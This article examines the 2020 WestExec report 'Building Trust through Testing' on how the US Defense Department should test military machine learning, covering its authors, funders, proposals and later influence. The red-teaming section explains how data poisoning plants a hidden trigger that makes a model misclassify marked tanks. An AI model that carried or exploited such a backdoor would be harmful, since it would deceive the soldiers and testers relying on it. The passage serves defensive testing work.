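# "Building Trust through Testing": the 2020 WestExec report on testing military machine learning

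## How the Pentagon tested weapons in 2020, and why the report was commissioned

*Building Trust through Testing* is a report on how the US Department of Defense should test machine learning systems before relying on them. Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz wrote it, and the consultancy WestExec Advisors released it on 5 October 2020, according to *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank that hosted the launch. *Building Trust through Testing* argues that the department's methods for testing weapons were poorly suited to machine learning, and that better testing would get such systems into service sooner because their users would have reason to trust them.

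Machine learning methods fit a system's behaviour to data instead of having a programmer write it as rules. Deep learning, named in the report's subtitle, uses many-layered neural networks to do this. An engineer can read a rule and see which cases need checking, but can't read a trained network in the same way. Trained networks also tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, a weakness known as brittleness.

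TEVV, short for "test and evaluation, verification and validation", is the Pentagon's term for everything people do to find out whether a system meets its specification and its users' needs.

### Verification, validation and the two stages of testing

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it serves its intended use in real conditions. A system can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, a program may find nine in ten trucks in a set of aerial photographs, as its specification requires, but still be useless to an analyst whose pictures are hazier and show trucks parked under netting.

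The Pentagon does this work in two main stages. Developmental testing takes place during design and building, and is meant to find faults and check technical requirements. In operational testing, which comes later, typical users try the system in realistic conditions and evaluators judge whether it works in its mission. The department's rules also require developmental testers to validate that a system functions in a mission context before it moves on, so the two stages don't correspond exactly to verification and validation.

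Those rules changed just after the report came out. On 19 November 2020 the Pentagon issued *DoD Instruction 5000.89 Test and Evaluation* (2020), which replaced two enclosures of an instruction from January 2015. Flournoy and her co-authors therefore wrote under the older text. The difference matters less than it might seem, because the strictest requirements come from Congress and the department has to follow them whatever its own instruction says.

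### The path of a conventional weapon

Under the process the Pentagon uses for major programmes, such as a new armoured vehicle, testers should be involved while officials are still writing the requirements, so that tests can measure each requirement. Once the programme has an office, the programme manager appoints a chief developmental tester, who chairs a working group of the people who will produce or use test data. That group writes the master plan for testing, which sets out the objectives, schedule, funding, and conditions for entering and leaving each phase.

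The contractor and the government then each run developmental tests. These cover technical performance, safety, reliability and vulnerability to cyberattack, and should give engineers enough data to trace a failure to its cause. The department next buys a small first batch, called low-rate initial production. A test agency from the relevant armed service runs the initial operational test on vehicles representative of that production. The programme may move to full production only after an independent report on the results has gone to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress.

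The law requires that last step. In 2020 the requirement was in section 2399 of Title 10 of the US Code; DOT&E's *Legislation* now lists it as section 4171. A separate statute requires tests of how well major systems survive attack, and how lethal munitions are, before full-scale production.

The instruction encourages developmental and operational testers to plan together and share data, because a fault costs less to fix while engineers are still designing the system. But each group keeps its own evaluation framework, with developmental testers connecting data to technical requirements and operational testers connecting it to questions about the mission. Joint planning can't replace the initial operational test where the law requires one.

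Some programmes move faster. The department normally skips the master plan for urgent needs, and the Secretary may let a programme postpone some tests until after troops have the equipment. Rapid prototyping and fielding programmes, meant to finish in two to five years, rely on an operational demonstration in which military personnel run the system with minimal help from the contractor. Software programmes are supposed to test automatically and often, with tools that an operational test agency has accredited, and to monitor the software continuously once it is running.

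This last route is the closest the 2020 rules came to what a machine learning system needs. But none of the instruction's section headings mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning, while cybersecurity, interoperability and navigation warfare each have a section. The main route is also meant for systems whose design eventually settles. One condition for taking a programme off the central oversight list is that its development has stabilised, with no significant upgrades under way. A model that its developers keep retraining on new data may never meet that condition. Under the rules, operational testers must test again after any change that materially alters performance, but they cannot know whether retraining has altered a model's performance without testing it.

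### Who oversees the tests

The programme manager pays for and carries out developmental testing. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sets the policy for it, approves the developmental test plans of the largest programmes, and looks after the department's ranges and other test facilities. The programme manager also has a budget and a schedule to protect, which is a fair reason to have someone else judge the final test.

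Other organisations handle operational testing, at two levels. Each service has its own test organisation; the GAO, Congress's audit office, lists the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force among them. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sits above these organisations. The abbreviation DOT&E refers to both the official and the office. Congress created the post in 1983, according to a Department of Defense budget paper that sought $93.3 million for the office's work in fiscal year 2020.

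Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, establishes the director's independence. The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The director can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval, and is independent of the under secretaries who develop and buy weapons. The same section defines operational testing as field testing "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users.

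Section 139 also bars the director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. This prevents the director from evaluating a system they helped to develop. But it also separates developmental from operational testing, which is awkward for machine learning because its development continues after delivery.

DOT&E's strongest power is that operational testing of programmes on its oversight list cannot begin until the director approves the plan in writing. The list includes every major acquisition programme, and the director can add others at any time because of their cost, their importance in combat, or interest from Congress or the department. For everything else, the service buying the system gives the approval. An inexpensive AI tool could easily stay off the list unless the director added it. This describes the office in 2020; the Pentagon ordered a reorganisation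 in May 2025, which Jones (2025) discusses in *After DOT&E*.

### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

In 2020, the Pentagon's central AI office was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was later absorbed into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The JAIC's head of testing was Jane Pinelis, a statistician who, according to CSET, had earlier directed testing for Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known early attempt to use machine learning for military purposes.

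According to *Former National Security Leaders Want DOD to Work More Collaboratively*, a FedScoop article that CSET reposted, the JAIC was working in the autumn of 2020 on many of the same problems that Flournoy and her co-authors described, and some of its officials gave them interviews. The article did not name the systems that the centre was testing or give any results, so it shows little about how good that work was. Pinelis told the launch audience that people inside the department feared testing would become a "bottleneck" for AI. She also said that testers had to consider how people behave when they work with an automated tool, and whether they use it in line with ethical principles.

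Military AI was hard to test. Pinelis told a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, that a robust test process has to verify that a system will work across the full range of conditions, according to the *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report*. The Pentagon's demanding requirements and unusual missions make that range difficult to cover. The department could not easily rely on industry either. Colonel Stoney Trent, the JAIC's chief of operations, told a conference that commercial firms were "poorly incentivized" to do this kind of development and testing, ExecutiveGov reported, and he wanted the department to encourage them to produce better tools. In 2023, the National Academies judged defence AI systems to be more complex and consequential than commercial ones, and subject to more regulation.

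The JAIC also had no formal role in the general testing rules. The responsibilities section of the November 2020 instruction lists only DOT&E and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The department had people who specialised in testing AI, but they were outside the chain that approved test plans for major weapons.

### The contract and the authors

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaking organisation, funded the report. The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. Its grant page, *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*, records a $540,000 contract, awarded in February 2020, to produce and distribute a report on how the Department of Defense could advance its policy, process and funding for the TEVV of deep learning systems. Luke Muehlhauser was the staff member who investigated the grant, which was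 part of the foundation's programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy says it updated the amount in October and November 2020 and again in May 2021, so $540,000 is most likely the total after those changes. The foundation does not give the original figure or explain the updates. Some of the later money may have gone toward promoting the report, since the contract paid for distribution as well as writing and the first update came in the month of release, but that is a guess.

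The foundation paid WestExec to write the report under a contractor agreement that specified the subject. The foundation says it publishes pages about such agreements only occasionally.

Flournoy co-founded WestExec Advisors, a strategic advisory firm, and was its managing partner. The firm's staff also wrote publicly about defence policy. In July 2020, Flournoy and Chefitz published a report with the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warning that the US military could lose its technological edge within a decade. WestExec's clients and funding later drew criticism.

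Flournoy had been Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from February 2009 to February 2012, after two more junior Pentagon posts in the 1990s. She had also co-founded and run the Center for a New American Security. Haines, a lawyer with an undergraduate degree in physics, had been Legal Adviser to the National Security Council, Deputy Director of the Central Intelligence Agency, and then President Obama's Principal Deputy National Security Advisor. Chefitz, a senior associate at WestExec, had worked on the legislative staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and as a research assistant at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy.

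These are careers in policy, law and intelligence. None of the posts that CSET listed for the three was in weapons testing, which makes the interviews with JAIC officials more important. The three people's backgrounds also help to explain why Open Philanthropy had asked for a report about policy, process and funding, since former senior officials know how those work.

### What CSET did

CSET hosted the launch webinar on 6 October 2020. The three authors appeared with Pinelis and Ashley Llorens, who ran the Intelligent Systems Center at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, moderated.

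It is less clear whether CSET also published the report. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) cites it as a CSET technical report and gives an address on CSET's website. However, CSET credited the release to WestExec in its notice, and the firm announced the report on its own site the day after, in *Michèle Flournoy co-authors report with Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz* (2020). CSET may have posted a copy, which would explain the citation. The evidence from the time supports calling it a WestExec report with a CSET launch.

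Open Philanthropy funded both the report and its host, CSET. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to start CSET, which is about a hundred times the WestExec contract. Muehlhauser was the investigator for that grant too. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million in August 2021. CSET's director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked at the foundation. These connections don't show that Open Philanthropy arranged the launch.

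The foundation explained at length why it funded CSET. It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, an earlier report by Danzig whose outreach it had also funded, that national security officials often concentrate too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly would make accidents and arms races involving AI much worse. For the WestExec contract, it said only that the work fell within its focus on the future of AI. Worry about accidents is still the most likely motive, since testing is an obvious way to prevent them.

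In the opening paragraphs that WestExec posted, "Building Trust through Testing" begins with "resurgent great power competition" and what machine learning could do for the armed forces, from quicker decisions on the battlefield to defending networks at machine speed. A funder afraid of accidents and a military afraid of falling behind can both want better tests, but they may disagree about how long to hold back a system that hasn't passed.

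## What the report said was wrong and what it proposed

Flournoy and her co-authors argued that better testing gets machine learning into service sooner, because commanders will not use systems they don't trust and sound testing gives them grounds for trust. CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing*, the web page for the launch event, adds the qualification that the timeline should fit operational need and US ethics as well as the pace of innovation. FedScoop reported that Flournoy defended the claim about commanders at the launch, saying that AI systems won't be useful without trust.

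The second step needs the most support. If a sound test shows that a system is bad, trust in it should fall and the department shouldn't field it, so better testing speeds up the adoption of good systems only. Adoption could plausibly still be faster overall, because a pass means more to a commander who knows that testers reject weak systems, and because engineers would find faults while they are still cheap to fix. But that is a claim about how officers respond to test results, and neither CSET's nor FedScoop's account of the report mentions any evidence for it.

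The first step is also weaker than it looks, because people sometimes rely on systems they have little reason to trust. An article on generative AI in War on the Rocks, a defence website, warns that operators may defer too readily to a model that gives fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. Good testing might well lead operators to use such a model less.

*Building Trust through Testing* would be easier to defend if its goal were calibrated trust. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article from Georgetown and the University of Iowa on the ethics of developing such weapons, defines this as reliance that matches how predictably a system performs in a given setting. By that standard, a test that lowers a commander's trust in a poor system has succeeded. The article also recommends that testers compare an AI component with the alternatives, including a human doing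 the same task, and sometimes the AI will do worse.

### Why one test is not enough

CSET listed three difficulties from the report: brittleness, data availability and the integration of AI into complex systems. It did not include the report's explanations, but other writers on military testing have described the same problems in detail. The National Academies reached a similar conclusion for the Air Force in 2023, finding that existing test procedures do not translate directly to AI, though enough carries over that testers aren't starting from scratch.

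Because machine learning systems are brittle, a good score is little evidence of how one will perform outside the test conditions. Conventional weapons have this problem to some extent, because nobody can test a missile in every kind of weather. But engineers can usually use physics to estimate how a missile will perform in conditions between those they tested, and they have no comparable theory for neural networks. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes the range of scenarios to test as "immense, if not infinite", and adds that operators may find it hard to tell when a system has left the conditions it can handle.

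The department often can't get the data it needs. Before a war, for example, there may be very few pictures of an adversary's newest vehicle under camouflage in winter. Developers need such pictures for training, and testers need different ones for evaluation, because a model's score on examples it has already learned from is a poor measure of how it will do on new ones. Test data also become less useful with reuse. Each time developers adjust the model based on test results, they fit it a little more closely to that test set, so testers need fresh examples for the next round. The most informative data may arrive only after troops have started using the system, too late for a one-time test.

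Training data also change the product. The same machine learning code trained on different data gives a different model, so engineers can't find every difference between two versions by comparing code, as they can with conventional software. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), guidance written for US national security agencies, gives data the same importance as code. It therefore calls for version control of both, so that testers can repeat earlier tests on a new version.

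Integrating a model with other components causes trouble even when the model stays the same. For example, a program that detects vehicles in drone video might take its input from a camera and a compression program, and send its output to a tracking program, a map display and a human operator. If a contractor updates the camera so that it sharpens edges, the detector receives inputs unlike any it has processed before. Developers might also make the detector more sensitive, so that it finds more trucks but raises more false alarms. A tracking program tuned to the old version might then perform worse. A test of the detector alone would show that it finds more trucks, but not that the whole system got worse. Even results from testing the whole system would be valid only until someone changed one of its parts.

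### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and does not come from the WestExec report. Suppose a detector makes errors on 2% of clear images and 20% of hazy ones, and 10% of the test images are hazy. Its overall error rate on the test is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%.

The army sends the detector to a region where 60% of images are hazy. Its error rate there is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20%, or 12.8%. In a thousand images, the operators see 128 errors instead of the 38 they would have expected from the test. The model hasn't changed, and the testers' arithmetic was correct. If the specification had allowed 5% errors, the detector would have passed in testing but would miss that standard anywhere with haze in more than about 17% of images.

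Testers should report the error rates for clear and hazy images separately, so that a commander can work out the average for local conditions. This helps only with conditions the testers thought of and had pictures of. If the test set contained no images taken through smoke, reweighting the clear and hazy results won't give the error rate in smoke.

A large number of successful trials doesn't solve this either. Suppose a different system goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The calculation only works if the trials are independent, and thirty video frames of the same parked truck are closer to one trial than to thirty.

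That bound applies only to the same model and the same mix of conditions. Suppose 30 of the 300 trials took place in haze. A system that never failed in clear air but failed 9.5% of the time in haze would have a one in twenty chance of completing the test without a failure. In a region with haze 60% of the time, it would fail 5.7% of the time, almost six times the bound. The bound also no longer applies if developers retrain the system after the test, however small they believe the change to be.

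*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* cites Flournoy and her co-authors for the view that testing should continue throughout a system's life, and that testers should repeat some of it when the system goes somewhere new. This goes further than the Pentagon's 2020 rule that operational testers test again after a change that materially alters performance. Moving to a hazier region doesn't change the detector, so a programme manager could easily decide that the rule didn't apply. Retesting may also have to be quick. Michael Boardman of DSTL, the British defence research laboratory, writes in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) that it might have to happen in theatre.

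### The coordinating team

The report makes 11 recommendations, according to *ONLINE Issues* (2020), published by ITEA, a professional association for testers. This section relies on the CSET and FedScoop accounts, which together describe six proposals, and not on the full text. It therefore leaves out some of the 11 and does not follow the report's order. Two of the six proposals, on red-teaming and private-sector practice, come from Flournoy and Chefitz's remarks at the launch and may not match numbered recommendations.

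The main organisational proposal was a body to coordinate TEVV within the Office of the Secretary of Defense. FedScoop described it as a cross-functional team, reporting to the office of the Deputy Secretary, with members from the armed services and the Pentagon's secretariats. It would mostly do research on testing, but would also assess particular models. The Pentagon already used such teams; Project Maven's official name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team.

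Having the team report to the Deputy Secretary makes sense. In 2020, several offices shared responsibility for testing. The Deputy Secretary is the department's second-highest official and ranks above the under secretaries and the services, so the team could take disputes to someone able to settle them. This would help most with integration, since a model built for one service may end up inside another's system. It could also get services to share data that others lack.

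Neither account mentions whether the team could approve a test plan or stop a system that failed. Without that power, the team would have to persuade programme managers who have schedules to keep. If it did have the power, it would overlap with DOT&E and need similar protection for its independence.

### Testing in proportion to risk

"Building Trust through Testing" also called on the department to develop a tailored, risk-based framework for machine learning testing and safety. Flournoy, a co-author, told the launch audience that a "one-size-fits-all approach" would not work, FedScoop reported. The range of uses listed in the opening that WestExec posted supports her point, since it includes predictive maintenance and personnel management as well as uses in battle.

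The accounts don't describe any risk levels or thresholds, but the arithmetic above can illustrate how such a framework could work. A program that suggests which truck engines to inspect might be acceptable with a failure rate below 1%, because a mechanic will look at the engine anyway. Showing this takes about 300 trials without a failure. For a program that helps to choose targets, the department might want a limit of 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 trials, and it might want that many in each important type of terrain and weather. Using the same number of trials for both programs would either waste money and time on the maintenance program or leave the targeting program recklessly undertested.

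A framework like this can partly address brittleness by confining a model to uses and conditions for which testers have enough evidence, though it can't make the model more robust. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* discusses two ways to set such limits: certifying only some of a system's functions at first, and gradually letting it do riskier tasks unsupervised, as hospitals do with junior doctors.

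Assigning the risk level is difficult. Programme managers would have an incentive to argue for a low one. The level can also change even if the software stays the same, for example if staff officers start using a program meant for sorting supply reports to guess where enemy units are. The framework would have to cover how people actually use a system, and somebody would have to keep checking that use.

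### Research and red-teaming

CSET reported that "Building Trust through Testing" called for the department to invest in priority research areas with industry and academia, but CSET didn't list the areas. All three difficulties need research, but brittleness probably needs it most, because testers had no general way to predict how a network would behave on unfamiliar inputs. A coordinating team could organise tests and share data, but such a method still had to be developed, so it was sensible to give the team a research role too. The proposal's weakness is that the department wanted to field systems soon, while the research might take many years or fail.

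According to CSET, Flournoy used the launch to call on the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to invest in red-teaming. She said "the adversary gets a vote" and would try to poison data or make systems malfunction.

In data poisoning, an attacker secretly adds altered examples to a model's training data. The attacker might add pictures of tanks with a small yellow square on the turret and label them as lorries. The resulting model could recognise ordinary tanks and pass every normal test, yet fail whenever an enemy painted a yellow square on a tank. Other attacks leave the training data alone and alter the finished model's inputs, for example by adding a pattern that causes errors.

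Random trials give almost no protection against this. The 300-trial bound holds only if conditions occur about as often in the field as they did in the test, but an attacker looks for an input that causes a failure and then uses it every time. A flaw that would show up in one in a million ordinary images could then show up in every image the attacker can influence. Red teams look for such flaws, so red-teaming addresses the worst cases of brittleness. It also addresses part of the data problem, since a department short of data may have to get it from sources it doesn't control.

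However, a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the system may still have a flaw that the red team lacked the time or skill to find, or didn't think to look for as an enemy might. New attacks also keep appearing, so red teams would have to retest systems already in service.

### Borrowing from industry

CSET reported that Chefitz suggested the department look at private-sector practices, including modelling and simulation, and standards for safety-critical systems. She also wanted the department to learn from accidents with commercial self-driving vehicles.

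Simulation mainly addresses the shortage of data. A computer can produce thousands of hazy scenes overnight, or put a simulated drone through situations too dangerous to stage. Llorens told the launch audience that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a test range. Simulation also helps with integration, because it can combine a model with the rest of a system before the hardware exists.

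But a simulator contains only what its builders put in it, and a model that works in simulated haze may fail in real haze. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* describes what happened when developers moved a flying program from a simulator to a real aircraft, with a test pilot aboard who could take over. Many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation gave the pilots reason to switch the program off. This was a failure of trust as much as of software. More hours in the same simulator would not have revealed it, but involving pilots earlier would have.

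Later writers have therefore put conditions on simulation. In 2024 CNAS, the think tank that Flournoy co-founded, recommended that test plans specify when testers will use simulation and how they will validate it, especially for systems that an enemy is likely to deceive. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* favors data from actual conditions where the risks are especially high. That preference is right, but such data are often hardest to get in those cases.

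Standards for safety-critical systems would demand more of developers than reporting an average score. Such standards typically require engineers to identify hazards and give evidence that they have controlled each one. They fit integration well because hazards often come from the way parts interact, but they are harder to apply to neural networks, where an engineer can't trace a dangerous output back to a faulty line of code. Industry's practices were also an imperfect example to follow, given the poor incentives that the JAIC's chief of operations had complained about.

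### Money, staff and ethics

"Building Trust through Testing" proposed that Congress give the department new budgetary authority to buy testing tools, studies and other help from private companies. It argued that the existing rules were not flexible enough, according to FedScoop, which didn't identify the rules. Of the six proposals, this one most clearly needed Congress to act. One likely problem is that Congress normally votes money separately for research, procurement and operations, while a model that developers keep retraining needs all three at once, and needs testing throughout. New authority could help fund repeated testing, which costs money every year and would soon exhaust a budget planned for one big test, but it would not solve any of the three technical difficulties.

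CSET also lists infrastructure and personnel among the things the report proposed to adapt, but describes no specific measures. Testing in many conditions requires computing power, well-labelled data, suitable ranges, and people who understand both statistics and military operations. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* also calls for common testbeds and test ranges, which would save each programme from building its own.

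CSET's page describes the report's goal as systems that are "values-based" as well as trustworthy and effective. The department had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and testing is one way to find out whether a system meets them. Some principles are easier to test than others. Testers can measure whether an operator can shut down a misbehaving system in time. It is much harder to test whether commanders will exercise appropriate judgement in using a system, because that depends on their training, their orders and the pressure they are under.

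## How the report was received

Richard Danzig moderated a friendly panel at CSET's launch webinar on 6 October 2020. Some of Pinelis's JAIC colleagues had given interviews for the report, and Open Philanthropy had funded both the report and CSET. CSET's published list of participants includes nobody from DOT&E or the services' own test organisations, although a new coordinating team for testing would have affected them most.

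Pinelis and Llorens added some difficulties of their own. Pinelis pointed out that testers have to consider how people behave with an automated tool, which means testing more than the software. As an invented example, suppose a detector and an analyst working alone each find 90% of the trucks in a set of photographs, and their mistakes are independent. If the analyst searches every photograph and also checks what the detector flagged, together they will find 99% of the trucks. If the analyst gets busy and checks only what the detector flagged, they will find 81%, which is worse than either alone. The software is identical in both cases, so testing the software alone could not reveal the difference.

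Llorens, who had earlier led projects that put machine learning into US Navy systems, talked about safety during tests. Newer technology was making it more feasible to try out autonomous systems on a range, but engineers still had to work out "which failsafe systems need to be built in". A failsafe might, for example, land a drone that strays outside a set area. This makes the test possible, but it also means testers never see what the drone would have done next. The failsafe needs testing too, and *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* later asked testers to pay special attention to whether such mechanisms work.

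### The fear of a bottleneck

The main dispute at the launch was with people inside the Pentagon who weren't there and who, Pinelis said, feared that testing would be a "bottleneck". Flournoy and others on the panel took the fear seriously. According to FedScoop, they warned that the United States could lose its technical advantage if the Defense Department didn't balance thorough testing against speed. Haines, summing up, said that testing would have to meet high standards while leaving room for some experimentation. According to CSET, she then asked whether the department could do this in a way that "promotes innovation as opposed to stifling it".

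The authors' answer has to be inferred from their proposals. Flournoy told the audience that the work would need "much greater coordination" among everyone involved in testing, which the proposed cross-functional team was meant to provide. The risk-based framework would spare low-risk systems the heaviest tests, and new budgetary authority would let the department buy testing tools from private companies.

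How well the report's proposals answer the worry about delay depends on the cause. If each service builds its own tools and repeats tests that another has already run, a coordinating team can remove the waste. If officials demand as much evidence for a maintenance program as for a targeting program, a risk-based framework will help. But the cause may be a shortage of testers, in which case the report's recommendation to keep testing throughout a system's life would make the delay worse.

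A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, gives an idea of how much worse. Suppose a test office can carry out ten evaluations a month, and four new systems arrive each month and all pass. Developers retrain every system in service once a quarter, and each new version needs another evaluation. After four and a half months, 18 systems are in service, so retests fill six of the ten monthly slots and new systems fill the other four. From then on, the office has a growing backlog.

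Suppose that, under a risk-based framework, half of the new systems need only automated checks, which take no evaluator time. The office can then support 24 higher-risk systems and doesn't reach its limit for a year. That is an improvement, but a queue still forms afterward. To keep up for longer, the office needs either more staff or tools that make each retest much quicker, so the proposal about budgets is probably the most relevant to this objection.

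The objection should be met only up to a point, though, because testing is meant to delay some systems. A process that never did so would be hard to distinguish from having no process. Testers who hold up a system that fails in haze are doing their job, even if a programme manager complains about the delay.

### Press coverage and the firm's interests

Press coverage was slight. CSET's event page lists one article, published on 7 October by FedScoop, which wrote that Flournoy's recommendation carried "special weight" because some people saw her as a frontrunner for defence secretary if Joe Biden won the election that November. Her possible appointment made the launch newsworthy, since the proposals might have become policy within months, but it was not evidence that they were right. Biden won but chose Lloyd Austin for the post.

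WestExec attracted more attention than its work on testing. In late 2020, journalists questioned its practice of keeping clients' names confidential while several people connected with the firm, including Haines, were heading for posts in the new administration. Critics later objected to Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington, often citing its funding for AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies. These complaints about the firm and the funder aren't relevant to whether the Pentagon was testing machine learning badly.

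One of them does raise a fair question about the report, however, because WestExec advised private clients while recommending that Congress make it easier for the department to buy from private companies. Without a list of those clients, an outsider can't tell whether any of them sold testing tools or stood to gain in some other way. Open Philanthropy paid for the work, but that doesn't remove the problem, because a consultancy can have a grant for one project and a client with an interest in the result. This possible conflict of interest isn't enough to reject the proposal, since the shortage of testing capacity would be just as real if a client profited from fixing it, but it is a reason to look for support from people with different interests.

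### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president. The commission delivered its final report on 1 March 2021, five months after the launch of the WestExec report, and devoted chapter 7 to whether people could rely on AI systems.

NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a summary of that chapter, starts from nearly the same argument as *Building Trust through Testing*: leaders won't adopt unreliable systems and operators won't use them. The commission added that Congress won't fund such systems and the public won't support them. It also gave the argument a better basis by taking the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, under which people need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the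 more they depend on it. The commission recognised that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others, so its goal was close to calibrated trust rather than simply more trust.

Many of the commission's recommendations would have been familiar to the launch audience. It wanted more federal research on testing, a framework built around continuous testing, and tools that the whole department could use. It also wanted the Pentagon to create or update test ranges that combine real equipment with simulation. On some points the commission went further. "Building Trust through Testing" discussed adapting the existing system, while the commission thought that AI needed "an entirely new type of TEVV". The commission also wanted NIST to provide and regularly update standards and metrics, which would give programme managers criteria that the Pentagon hadn't written for itself.

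The report and the commission differed more on who should be in charge. The commission's summary recommends a full-time, senior official for responsible AI in each armed service and each department critical to national security, who would run training and shape procurement policy. It doesn't propose a coordinating team for testing. Only the Department of Defense already had a dedicated lead. Such an official might be well placed to stop a service from buying a system it couldn't test, but would have many duties besides testing.

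Few people know how to do the red-teaming Flournoy called for, so *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, the guidance behind the chapter, suggests that agencies consider setting up pools of AI red-teamers, at the level of a whole service or higher, to work on many projects. It also raises the possibility of talks with strategic competitors about common standards for testing AI safety and reliability, to make accidental escalation less likely. The idea of such talks is closer to Open Philanthropy's fear of accidents and arms races than anything in the CSET and FedScoop accounts of the WestExec report.

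The evidence that all this reflects WestExec's influence is poor. None of the six notes to NSCAI's summary cites the report. Neither do the notes to the recommended testing practices in *Key Considerations*, which mostly cite technical research, including work by Google engineers on the hidden difficulties of maintaining machine learning systems. The commission had also published an earlier version of the guidance in July 2020, about three months before the WestExec report came out.

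A likelier explanation is that the same ideas were circulating among a fairly small group of people who knew each other well and could pass ideas in either direction without citing them. Jason Matheny, one of the four commissioners who worked on ethics and responsible AI, was CSET's founding director. Another commissioner, Robert Work, had been Deputy Secretary of Defense and had run CNAS, the think tank that Flournoy co-founded.

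This also weakens the commission as a second opinion. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and those companies had their own reasons to want the Pentagon to buy more technology. All 15 commissioners approved the commission's final report. Their agreement with Flournoy and her co-authors is decent evidence that specialists in Washington saw the same problem, but it doesn't settle the question about commercial interests.

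### Later citations

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Air Force, makes a similar diagnosis in its opening sections without citing the WestExec report there. It traces part of the problem to the Air Force's habit of treating developmental and operational testing as separate phases, which worked well for aircraft.

The article on the ethics of developing AI-enabled weapons cites the report to support testing throughout a system's life. *Real-World AI Evaluation*, a March 2026 white paper by Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, cites it alongside another source for the point that many organisations' policies require TEVV but few organisations can produce evidence about systems in actual use.

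Their proposed remedy addresses the question Pinelis raised at the launch. Schwartz and Waters want thousands of people to do realistic tasks with an AI system, then report where they relied on it, worked around it or gave up. A scripted program would run the same scenarios without people, and evaluators would score both sets of results by the same criteria. The gap between the two would indicate how much of a system's performance depends on its users. In the truck example, such a comparison could reveal that an analyst had stopped searching the photographs.

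But the white paper describes a facility still under development, for commercial systems in fields such as education and consumer services. Its remote volunteers would work on stand-in tasks that protect them from harm. Such tests seem unlikely to reproduce the pressure on a tired officer choosing targets, so the method would need a lot of adapting before the Pentagon could use it. The citation suggests little more than that the report had a few readers outside defence.

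### What the authors did next

Haines, who co-wrote the report, was Director of National Intelligence from January 2021 to January 2025. The director oversees the US intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the Department of Defense, but has no authority over DOT&E or the tests that a new weapon must pass. Haines therefore couldn't carry out the report's main proposals in that job. The post was more relevant to Flournoy's call for the intelligence agencies to invest in red-teaming. The director's office had adopted ethical principles for AI before Haines arrived.

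Flournoy stayed at WestExec, and when the NSCAI published its final report in March 2021, she called for the United States and its allies to establish ethical principles and international standards for AI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021). International standards would cover much more than the Pentagon's own test rules, and would need the agreement of governments that buy weapons in quite different ways.

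By April 2023 she was also a member of a commission on how the Pentagon adopts new technology, according to its interim report (Atlantic Council, 2023). The Atlantic Council, a think tank, convened the commission, and Mark Esper, a former defence secretary, and Deborah Lee James, a former Air Force secretary, co-chaired it.

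## What became of the proposals, 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2026 the Department of Defense adopted several practices, mostly as written guidance, that resemble what Flournoy and her co-authors had proposed. JAIC officials were already working on many of the same problems in 2020, so a resemblance isn't evidence that the report led to a policy. In May 2025 the department also ordered cuts that removed about two-thirds of the civilian posts at DOT&E, its independent test office.

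### Coordination

The department doesn't appear to have set up the proposed cross-functional team for testing. The nearest equivalent is the CDAO, which replaced the JAIC in 2022 and is principally responsible for developing and deploying AI across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit. CDAO officials told the auditors that its Responsible AI Division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, which is very close to the 2020 report's argument.

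The proposed team would have worked only on testing, whereas the CDAO sets policy and provides training and other services for military AI in general. The CDAO leaves the armed services and defence agencies to put its responsible AI policy into practice. They can discuss problems in a forum that the CDAO runs, but GAO recommended that the CDAO define the members' roles and how often they meet.

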